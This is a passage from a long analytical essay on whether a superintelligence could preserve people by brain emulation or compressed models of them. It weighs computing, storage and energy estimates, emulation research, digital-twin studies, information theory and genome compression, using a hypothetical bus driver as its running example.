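Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the spiking network seems to be ten times too low. Their table gives 10^18 operations a second, but they assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10^19. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website of a large review of the field, also puts a human-scale simulation at about 10^19 operations a second, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). The uncertainty is larger than this agreement suggests, because the website's figure for a mouse brain is 50 to 100 times the one in the review itself.

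Adding detail to an emulation increases the computing it needs much more than the memory. An electrophysiological emulation needs 25% more memory than a spiking network but at least a thousand times more computing, because it has to update every compartment of every neuron ten thousand times a second.

Emulation is practical only if details below some level don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A program that emulates an old games console can track the ones and zeros and ignore the electrons in the chips because computers have this property. Turbulent water lacks it, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. If the brain also lacked scale separation, a program that emulated it at any practical level of detail would gradually diverge from the brain's own causal processes.

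In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most of the experts thought the right level of detail was between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would have to represent protein complexes or their positions. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least a spiking network, and others thought it would take at least electrophysiology. The poll is weak evidence, because it was informal and the people polled were interested enough in brain emulation to attend a workshop on it. Even between the spiking network and the metabolome, the computing required differs by a factor of ten million.

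### Matching a brain's abilities is a different question

People often quote a much lower figure for the brain's computing power. For his Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. He thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed. His estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10^13 to 10^17.

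Carlsmith asked how much computing a machine needs to match human abilities by any method, whereas an emulation has to use the brain's own method. A pocket calculator multiplies better than Dorothy with hardly any computing, but an emulation of Dorothy multiplying has to simulate billions of neurons. A working emulation could do everything she can, so the computing it needs is an upper limit on what her abilities require. But a machine that matched her abilities with 10^15 operations a second might have nothing in it that corresponds to her or her brain.

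So a superintelligence can't use Carlsmith's figure to estimate how much computing it needs to preserve people by emulation. The figure is more useful for estimating what else the superintelligence could do with the same computers.

### What researchers have reproduced so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. The worm is a millimetre long and has only 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram (connectome) in 1986. One of the most complete models of the worm, BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. Real worms also sleep, search for food and learn to avoid smells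 they associate with harm, none of which the model does yet.

Another approach is to learn to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings, without copying the mechanism that produces it. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues used the rate at which predictions improved with more data to calculate that predicting 180 time steps instead of about 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

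Models of the fruit fly have been more successful. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain, with over 50 million synapses taken from its connectome. All the neurons follow the same simple rule, and the researchers adjusted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They checked the model against experiments on feeding and grooming, for example by simulating the taste of sugar and seeing which neurons responded. Its predictions were correct in 91% of 164 tests.

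The success of such a crude model suggests that wiring can explain a lot of behaviour without much chemistry. But feeding and grooming circuits are fairly direct routes from a sensation to a movement. The tests did not cover anything like Dorothy's fear of dogs, which depends on what one individual learned decades ago. The model also had no body, and its neurons fired only when stimulated. Other groups have built virtual flies that walk and fly realistically, but they mostly used artificial neural networks to control them instead of a copy of the fly's brain.

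Mammals are much harder to emulate. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, they had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of its long fibres. Billeh and colleagues built a detailed model of a smaller region and tuned it to match recorded firing rates. A later team found that the model's electrical currents were wrong and had to change the strengths of its connections and add feedback from other regions.

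The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It contains around 16,000 cells, and people had proofread only 104 of them when the data was first released. Lu and colleagues have nevertheless simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Nobody has a human connectome, so they used brain imaging to estimate how many connections run between regions. After tuning, the simulation reproduced much of the activity in brain scans of a person doing a visual task. If Dorothy had been that person, the simulation would have contained roughly the right number of connections between her brain regions, but none of her actual synapses.

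### Why nobody knows the right level

When a simulation fails, researchers often can't tell whether it needs finer parts or has the right parts with the wrong settings. For example, Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't go where the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. A better model might need to represent those chemicals explicitly, or a few extra connections might approximate their effects. Nobody has tested this, because no existing worm simulation includes neuropeptides, which are among the most important of these chemicals.

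Very different settings can produce the same activity, so a simulation that reproduces a brain's activity may still have the wrong settings. Zanichelli and colleagues make this point about the Blue Brain Project, which built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in rat cortex. To find the right settings, researchers need the wiring, molecules and recorded activity of the same animal, as well as data on what happens when they interfere with particular neurons. Datasets with even the wiring and the activity are very rare. No experiment has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see each signal.

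The project's short summary, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), concludes that the main barrier is the shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade.

A superintelligence could probably collect the data more easily than we can. It could then run a test that Sandberg and Bostrom propose, which is to simulate some brain tissue in as much detail as possible, simplify the model step by step, and see when its behaviour changes. The first emulations might therefore be much more detailed than later ones. The superintelligence would only have to do this research once and could apply the answer to everyone.

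### A raw scan and the wiring inside it

The storage needed depends heavily on what the superintelligence keeps. A human brain has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so a microscope scan that divides it into cubes 10 nanometres wide produces 1 to 1.4×10^21 cubes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that, at two bytes per cube, the raw scan takes up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Their website gives half that, which would match one byte per cube.

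The spiking network in Sandberg and Bostrom's table needs only 8 petabytes, so the raw scan is roughly 300,000 times larger than the wiring extracted from it. Most of the scan is repeated images of the same fibres and images of the insides of cells. One compression method tested on brain images makes them up to 128 times smaller without harming the tracing of neurons afterwards. At that maximum, a scan would take about 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes), still a few thousand times more than the wiring.

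For eight billion people, the raw scans would come to about 2×10^31 bytes and the wiring data to about 6×10^25. All the world's digital storage in 2025 held about 1.6×10^22 bytes. Storing that much data wouldn't require much matter, though. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski demonstrated storing data in DNA at 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the wiring data would weigh about 300 tonnes. The raw scans would weigh about 90 million tonnes, or 700,000 tonnes after compression, which is still less than a small asteroid.

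Deleting the raw scan is risky until somebody knows which details matter. Suppose the superintelligence keeps only Dorothy's wiring and later learns that a synapse's strength depends on its internal structure. It can't recover that structure from a list of connections. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep raw data for this reason. Even a raw scan from an electron microscope shows few of the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves. Other microscopes can show such molecules when they are labelled with coloured dyes, but the data grow with the number of colours, so thirty colours would take 60 to 84 zettabytes per person before compression.

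Making the scans may be harder than storing them. At present speeds, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Imaging eight billion brains would take more than two quadrillion microscope-years, so a superintelligence that wanted to scan everyone would need a far faster method.

### The power needed to run everyone

A good AI chip today can perform about 10^15 simple operations a second on roughly a kilowatt, or about 10^12 operations per joule. An emulation that needs 10^18 operations a second would use about a million watts on such chips. The table gives the same calculation for eight billion people at three levels of detail and compares the result with the Sun's output of 3.8×10^26 watts. The last column assumes hardware close to a physical limit, explained below.

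| Level of detail | Operations per second for each person | Power for each person today | Power for 8 billion people today | Share of the Sun's output | Power for 8 billion people near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 8×10^15 watts | 1 part in 48 billion | 3×10^10 watts |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10 gigawatts | 8×10^19 watts | 1 part in 4.8 million | 3×10^14 watts |
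| Metabolome | 10^25 | 10 terawatts | 8×10^22 watts | 1 part in 4,800 | 3×10^17 watts |

If the spiking network needs 10^19 operations a second, its power figures are ten times higher. They would still be tiny compared with the Sun's output, but very large by Earth's standards. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts in total, so even the figure of 8×10^15 watts is 400 times that, and about 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Electrophysiological emulation of everyone would use several hundred times as much power as all of that sunlight provides, so a superintelligence with today's chips would have to collect energy in space.

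These figures are also too low for today's computers, because a brain simulation spends much of its time moving data between chips instead of calculating. Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics processors, and their simulation still ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. If each processor used about 300 watts, running the simulation in real time would have taken roughly 270 to 500 megawatts, hundreds of times the one megawatt in the table, even though it had only about a twentieth of the synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom assume.

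Better hardware could use far less energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each operation erases about a thousand bits, hardware could perform at most around 3×10^17 operations per joule, 300,000 times more than today. At that limit, emulating everyone as a spiking network would take 30 billion watts, about the output of thirty large power stations. Emulating everyone at the metabolome level would take somewhat more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

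Emulation could need even less energy than this limit implies. The minimum heat falls with temperature, so a computer in deep space could in principle be about a hundred times more efficient if it could get rid of its waste heat. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could go further, though probably at lower speeds. Better algorithms might also produce the same result with fewer operations.

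Running people slowly also reduces the power they need. Dorothy at a tenth of normal speed uses a tenth of the power and notices no difference unless she looks at a clock outside her simulation. But she uses no less energy for each hour she experiences, so slowing her down only helps a superintelligence that is temporarily short of power and has plenty of time.

### What else the same resources could run

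A small share of the Sun's energy can still power a large amount of computing. A superintelligence that emulated eight billion people at the metabolome level would use 8×10^34 operations a second. If an artificial worker as capable as a person needs 10^15 operations a second, which is Carlsmith's figure, the same computing could instead run 8×10^19 workers, or ten billion for every human preserved. If a spiking network is detailed enough to preserve a person, the number falls to a thousand workers per human.

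This is the best argument against assuming that a superintelligence will emulate people just because it has plenty of resources to do so. The argument is weak, though, if the superintelligence sets aside a fixed share of its resources for humans, or if it has a limited goal and soon has no use for more workers.

In one version of the argument, a superintelligence might regard Dorothy's living body as a very inefficient use of matter. The engineer Eric Drexler outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 operations a second, not counting its power supply and cooling. Dorothy's body has the volume of about 70,000 sugar cubes. The same volume of these computers could run 70 million people as spiking networks, 7,000 at the electrophysiological level, or seven at the metabolome level.

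However, a superintelligence is unlikely to run short of matter. All human bodies together make up about a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and it could build its computers from rock. Even near the physical limit, Drexler's computers filling the volume of one human body would use over 200 megawatts, so power and cooling would probably limit it long before matter did.

Whether uploads need fewer resources than living people, as Greenblatt assumes, depends on the emulation's level of detail and on how efficiently the superintelligence can grow food. Dorothy's body runs on about 100 watts, including about 20 for her brain. Growing her food takes a few hundred kilowatts of sunlight, if she needs an average person's share of the world's cropland. Emulating her as a spiking network would use a megawatt on today's chips, but only 3 watts on hardware near the physical limit. On that same hardware,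 an electrophysiological emulation would use about 33 kilowatts, which is more than her body uses but less than the sunlight for her food. A metabolome-level emulation would use 33 megawatts, much more than keeping her alive in a shelter.

The level of detail also determines how many people a small allowance of power can support. Suppose the superintelligence has reached only the Sun and gives humans a trillionth of the Sun's output, or 3.8×10^14 watts. With today's chips, that would run 380 million people as spiking networks, 38,000 at the electrophysiological level, or 38 at the metabolome level. With hardware near the physical limit, the same power could run everyone at the electrophysiological level, but only about 11 million people at the metabolome level. The superintelligence could store the rest until it had more power, or run everyone at less than a seven-hundredth of normal speed.

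## Abstract models: what could be left out of a mind

A superintelligence with too little computing power to emulate everyone could instead represent each person with a simpler program. It could simplify a mind in at least three ways, each of which would lose something different.

### Three ways to simplify a person

The superintelligence could keep the layout of Dorothy Pell's brain and replace its detailed parts with simpler ones that do the same jobs. It could swap each simulated neuron, with all its compartments and currents, for a small network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.

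A superintelligence could also rebuild Dorothy's mental functions on a different design. She knows her way around Leeds, and her brain stores that knowledge in neural connections that don't look like a map. A satnav does the same job with a database of roads and a search for the shortest path. It does the job better than she does, which makes it a less accurate model of her. When a road closes, Dorothy always goes the long way round past the infirmary, and the satnav will do that only if a designer knows about the habit and adds it.

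Or it could fit a model to her behaviour alone. It would collect her letters, her votes and everything she has said on her bus, and train a program to produce more like them, without working out how her brain produced them.

Replacing parts requires a scan but no theory of how the whole mind works, while rebuilding functions requires such a theory. Fitting behaviour requires neither, so it's the only one of these methods that anyone can use on a whole person today. But the records provide little evidence for how the program should behave in situations unlike those recorded.

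Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to copy the firing of a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A network needed five to eight layers to get the firing right to the millisecond, but a single hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron. So a designer who treats Dorothy's neurons as simple switches would probably lose something, although a program can predict when a neuron fires without representing its individual currents. The experiment tested the copied neuron alone, so it did not show what would happen in a brain, where each copy's small errors would reach thousands of other neurons.

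Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching videos and trained a network to predict each neuron's response to new videos. After a little extra training, the network also worked for new mice, and it could predict responses to artificial patterns quite unlike the videos. It also predicted the types of the neurons and some of the connections between them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recover a mechanism from its activity. But predicting how a mouse's visual neurons respond to what it sees is a long way from predicting what the mouse will do next.

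### Superfluous for what purpose?

Dorothy's optician already has an abstract model of her, made up of six numbers, three for each eye. It leaves out almost everything about her. This doesn't make her glasses any worse, but her brother would find the model a poor substitute for her.

Which parts of a mind a model can leave out depends on what the model is for. An optician needs a woman's prescription but not her memory of a dog bite, and someone who wants to know whether she will forgive her brother can ignore the prescription too. Engineers similarly simulate a car crash without representing every molecule in the bonnet, because no single molecule affects how the bonnet crumples.

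Extra detail can make a model less useful. *Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) considers simulated societies whose members are large language models, programs that learn to continue text from enormous amounts of writing. It argues that such agents can be too expressive and detailed, because a model of a society should be simple enough for researchers to interpret. A superintelligence could interpret far more than a human researcher can, but if it only wanted to know how traffic builds up in Leeds, it would still have no use for the drivers' opinions of their relatives.

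### The fewest bits for a given error

Information theory has an exact version of this trade-off, called rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Let X be the full record of a person and Y an approximate one. The designer chooses a penalty d(X, Y) for each possible error and a tolerance D for the average penalty. The fewest bits that will do are

R(D) = min I(X; Y)

where the minimum covers every method of approximation whose average penalty is at most D. The quantity I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much the approximate record reveals about the full one.

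Suppose that Dorothy's character consisted of 100 yes-or-no dispositions, such as whether she likes dogs and whether she would lend a stranger her phone. Suppose also that the dispositions are independent and that each is as likely to be yes as no. An exact record takes 100 bits. If the penalty is simply the share of wrong answers, the formula for each disposition becomes

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

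With 10% of answers wrong, H(0.1) is about 0.47, so each disposition needs 0.53 bits and Dorothy needs about 53.

It may seem odd that a tenth of the answers accounts for nearly half the bits. The obvious way to save space is to record 80 answers and toss a coin for the other 20, which gets ten wrong on average and takes 80 bits. A better method starts with an enormous catalogue of complete answer sheets. The superintelligence finds a sheet that agrees with Dorothy on about 90 answers and stores only its number in the catalogue. Because it doesn't care *which* ten answers are wrong, a catalogue of roughly 2^53 sheets will nearly do. (The exact limit is one that codes approach as they handle longer lists, so a single list of 100 needs a few bits more.)

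The number of bits changes a great deal with the errors that the designer decides to count:

| What the record has to get right | Fewest bits |
|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 100 |
| 99% of answers | 92 |
| 90% of answers | 53 |
| 75% of answers | 19 |
| Every answer it gives, but it may leave 10% blank | 90 |
| Ten particular answers, and nothing else | 10 |
| Only how many of the 100 answers are yes | About 4.4 on average |

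A record of Dorothy's preferences that is 90% right could get 90 trivial ones right and be wrong about dogs and her brother, and the penalty would be the same as for ten trivial mistakes. Someone who cares about Dorothy would want to penalize some errors more, but the theory can't determine how much more.

Real people also have some dispositions more often than others. Suppose 90% of people give the same answer to each of the 100 questions. An exact record of Dorothy then takes only about 47 bits. If the superintelligence accepts a 10% error rate, it needs to store nothing about Dorothy, because it can predict the usual answer to every question and be right 90% of the time.

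### How much a person remembers

Real people have far more than 100 dispositions. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist who calculated the minimum heat of erasing a bit) tried to measure part of the total in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He looked at experiments in which people read text or studied pictures and later took a memory test. From their scores, adjusted for lucky guesses, he calculated how many bits they must have retained. People seemed to store at most about two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, this gives roughly a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes.

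A person's memories would need about 60 million times less storage than the 8 petabytes Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for a spiking network. Stored in DNA at the density Erlich and Zielinski demonstrated, everyone's memories would weigh less than five grams in total, compared with 300 tonnes for everyone's wiring.

The billion-bit figure is an estimate of what memory tests can detect. It excludes most of what Dorothy has learned to do with her lips when playing the cornet, and it is based on the assumption that people learn from ordinary life about as fast as they do in a laboratory. It also leaves out the mind needed to interpret the memories. "We quarrelled over Mum's house" is a very short record, but only someone who already knows what houses, mothers and quarrels are can understand it. A billion bits might be a reasonable guess at how much Dorothy has consciously learned, but a program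 that could remember it as she does would have to be larger.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Researchers have recently fitted models to the behaviour of real people on a large scale. They usually give a language model a record of someone and tell it to answer questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model chose the same answer as the person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the people answered the questions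 again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time. The model therefore matched people's original answers 85% as often as they did themselves (69% divided by 81%).

But a twin given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on the same scale, so most of the score didn't depend on the interview.

A revised version of the paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and tests more directly whether the twins resemble particular people. Twins given only demographic information agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no information about the person, 75% of the time. Twins given both the interview and a set of survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time, so the extra information made them more individual. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained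 the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten.

The twins did much worse at predicting how people would behave in games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, depending on the information they were given about the person. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices shifted by only 0.21 between sessions, so more accurate predictions were possible, but two hours of a person's life story didn't help the twins make them.

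### What a high score can hide

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, and then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. For each answer they calculated

accuracy = 1 − (difference between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

If Dorothy answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic information and 0.734 for a model given no personal information. Even random answers scored 0.629.

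Peng and colleagues also calculated correlations across people for each outcome. These measure whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers, so a model that gives the same answer for everyone can't do well. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in their original paper, but they compared each person's answers with the twin's across different questions. Nearly everyone rates kindness above littering, so a twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers most people would give.

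Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these effects more carefully. They treat an answer as the sum of four parts:

answer = average answer to that question + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose the average person rates dogs at 70 out of 100, and Dorothy rates them at 18. She is a little grumpy and tends to answer most questions 5 points below everyone else, which is her person signal. She particularly dislikes dogs, which lowers her rating by another 50 points, and that is her person-by-item signal. Today she is 3 points more generous than usual, which is noise.

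Ahn and colleagues could estimate the size of these parts because one of their four datasets recorded people's answers to the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answers, 39% was noise, 6% was person signal and 55% was person-by-item signal. The language model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. It might capture Dorothy's general grumpiness, but it would miss most of what she feels about dogs.

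The answers were partly predictable, because a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, but an earlier answer exists only for questions that somebody has already asked. Richer descriptions, different models and different prompts still left most of the signal unrecovered. Training models further on human answers reduced the share they recovered in both cases that Ahn and colleagues tested.

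In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed an earlier evaluation that had made twins look good, the twins were 89% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, and the average answer was 93% as accurate. This comparison is slightly unfair to the twins, because the average comes from other people's answers to the same questions, which the language model never saw. But a superintelligence with records of everyone would have those averages, and it would learn very little about its model of Dorothy from a score it could get without using any information about her.

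The twins did carry some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person with someone else's predictions, the share of individual variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The model captured individual differences much better on questions about government policy than on other questions. The experiment can't show whether the records lacked the rest of the information or the model failed to use it. A simple statistical method explained two to three times as much of the individual variation from the same records, but it could also learn from other people's answers.

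Low average errors can be especially misleading about unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait and often predicted scores too close to the middle for people at the extremes.

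Digital twins can also be less biased than the people they model. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models for 16 effects that appeared in a human sample, many of them well-known biases. The best model reproduced 11 and the worst only 5. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Another task measures how much an irrelevant number shifts people's guesses about how many countries Africa has. One model's twins ignored the number and gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. A twin that did this would fail as a model of Dorothy, even though its answer was correct.

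The way companies train assistants may be part of the problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that training a language model further after its initial training on text makes it behave less like people, across model families and sizes. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), research with the same human dataset found that asking a chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about individuals.

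### Centaur and its critics

Training models on human choices might make them more human, even if ordinary training does the opposite. Binz, Akata and colleagues tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) with a model called Centaur. They collected more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, wrote them out as text, and trained the large language model Llama to predict the choices. The training added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the number in the original model.

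They then tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what the person chose. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. This means Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that differed from its training data, including a three-option gambling task and a set of logical reasoning problems.

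Centaur predicts each choice after seeing the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. It can therefore adapt to someone over a few minutes, but the experiments don't test whether it could keep track of anyone for longer. When Binz and colleagues ran it on its own choices, it reproduced the range of strategies in the human population. That is useful for studying populations, but the test didn't require Centaur to imitate any particular person. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur performed worse than those they built on GPT models.

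In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) questioned how Centaur makes its predictions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions, so that its input showed what people had pressed but not what they were trying to do. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of button presses, it beat them on two. They concluded that Centaur exploits statistical patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate. It also uses the rest of the text, since it did better with the original instructions than in any of the altered versions.

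They also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur should then have predicted J every time, but it kept predicting the choices that people had made under the old instructions. A model that copies behaviour without its causes can work as long as conditions stay the same, but we should expect it to fail like this when they change. If Dorothy's circumstances changed, her model might keep behaving as it did before.

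Critics have found other signs that Centaur doesn't work as people do. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't, and that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism without defending it. These are serious objections to using Centaur as a theory of the mind, and they matter much more to a superintelligence that wants Dorothy to survive than to one that only wants forecasts.

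### Is there any shortcut?

Some limits of present models may only reflect poor modelling, which a superintelligence could improve on with better methods and far more data. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that other limits would remain however clever the AI was. It suggests that the shortest program that captures a human life, whose length is known as the Kolmogorov complexity, might be as long as the life. It also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. If people are like this, no simplified model can fully predict them, and an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep living humans to observe.

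The essay treats high Kolmogorov complexity and computational irreducibility as parts of one argument, but a system can have either property without the other. A short program can produce the digits of pi, but it needs a lot of computing to reach the later ones. A list of a million coin tosses has no short description, yet anyone can look up the last toss immediately. The Kolmogorov complexity of Dorothy's record affects how much storage she needs, while irreducibility affects how much computing it takes to run her, and might do so even if her record turned out to be quite short.

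The essay also uses chaos to support its claim, citing a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about colliding billiard balls. To predict the ninth collision, you have to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and to predict the 56th, for every particle in the universe. If human affairs are even slightly like this, exact prediction is impossible in practice.

Chaos would probably make a simpler model drift away from Dorothy, but this doesn't favour full emulation, because an emulation would drift too. The most any copy can do is act as she might have acted, and chaos alone doesn't show that a simpler model can't do that.

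The obvious reply to the irreducibility argument is that a simplified model can be accurate enough for the AI's purpose. The essay accepts this for routine tasks, but warns that an unpredictable invention or a change in culture could upset a coarse forecast. Whether they would depends on what the AI is trying to forecast. We can predict that January in Leeds will be colder than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Similarly, a superintelligence could estimate how many people will take the bus on Monday without modelling any individual passenger.

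It would have more trouble predicting whether Dorothy will speak to her brother by the spring. That might depend on a passenger's chance remark, how she slept the night before, and which memories the remark brought back. A statistical model could give a probability, but to generate a convincing course of events, a model would have to simulate those days in some detail. If her mind is irreducible at the level that matters, that would take about as many steps as emulating her at that level. Nobody has shown that her mind is irreducible in this way. Her neurons might be irreducible while her decisions follow from something much simpler, just as the molecules in a car bonnet are harder to predict than the dent.

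Even a sound version of the argument would protect few people. One commenter pointed out that the only way to know more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI devoted to learning everything might turn people into computers for calculating pi. Another thought an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but would have no further use for the humans once the simulations matched. The essay's author doubted that the simulations could ever match, and the commenter replied that even if they could, the AI would need an original to check them against. That would be a reason to keep a sample of people, which might not include Dorothy.

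## A prototype with variations

"A prototype with variations" can mean either a compressed record of everyone or a sample of people. To compress everyone, a superintelligence would keep a template and a complete list of how each person differs from it, so nobody would be lost. If it instead kept only a typical human and a range of variants, it would lose nearly all the people who actually lived.

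The two plans are easy to confuse because both start by working out what people have in common. A superintelligence could switch from compression to a sample by deleting most of the lists. Someone searching a compressed archive for Dorothy Pell would find her, but a sample would contain at best someone similar, such as another bus driver who dislikes dogs.

### How genomes compress

Geneticists already store people's DNA as a prototype with variations. A human genome is about three billion letters long and, at two bits per letter, takes up about 750 megabytes. Any two people have the same letter at nearly every position, so a program can store one reference genome and record only where each person differs from it.

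Christley and colleagues did this with the genome of James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, in *Human genomes as email attachments* (2009). According to the project's web page, UC Irvine's *DNAzip*, compression shrank the list of Watson's differences from about 84 megabytes to about 4, and decompressing it restored the original list. Stanford Engineering's *making personalized medicine practical* reports that a later team compressed the same genome to 2.5 megabytes. At 4 megabytes each, the genomes of eight billion people would fill 32 petabytes, only four times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for the wiring of one brain.

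These files are useless without the reference. If a superintelligence lost its template, it would lose everybody at once, although it could easily keep spare copies. The 4 megabytes also leave out the sequencing machine's raw data, which can run to many terabytes per person. The method is therefore lossless only for the finished sequence, just as a complete list of differences in Dorothy's wiring would be lossless only for the wiring.

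### A template that is right about everyone

About 47 bits are enough for Dorothy's 100 dispositions if 90% of people give the usual answer to each question, because her record only has to list her differences. Suppose she departs from the usual answer on ten of them. Her record is then a list of ten numbers between 1 and 100, which would take 70 bits at seven bits each. But their order doesn't matter, and there are only about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from a hundred, so 44 bits are enough to pick out hers. Some people have seven exceptions and others have thirteen, so recording the number of exceptions takes a few more bits, which brings the average to about 47.

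The template records nothing about any individual, yet it predicts Dorothy's answers better than a random stranger's answers would. She agrees with the template on about 90 answers but with a stranger on only about 82, because either she or the stranger may give an unusual answer. If a superintelligence judged each stored mind by how closely it resembled people in general, the template would score highest.

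Few people match the prototype. About one person in 38,000, or roughly 210,000 people worldwide, would give the usual answer to all 100 questions. With 1,000 questions, almost certainly nobody would.

### Whether minds compress as genomes do

The main argument that human minds are similar enough to compress well comes from evolutionary biology. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that human nature can be universal even though every person is genetically unique. They reason that complex psychological adaptations need many genes, which sexual reproduction shuffles in each generation. If all those genes varied from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit a full set.

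Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, used a simplified eye to illustrate why complex adaptations have to be nearly universal within a species. If the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each needed one gene, and each gene independently occurred in 20% of people, only 1 person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Evolution can't build complex machinery from parts that so rarely occur together. Yudkowsky described a "deep pool" of shared adaptations under a "surface froth" of variation. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he concluded that we must all be "very nearly clones".

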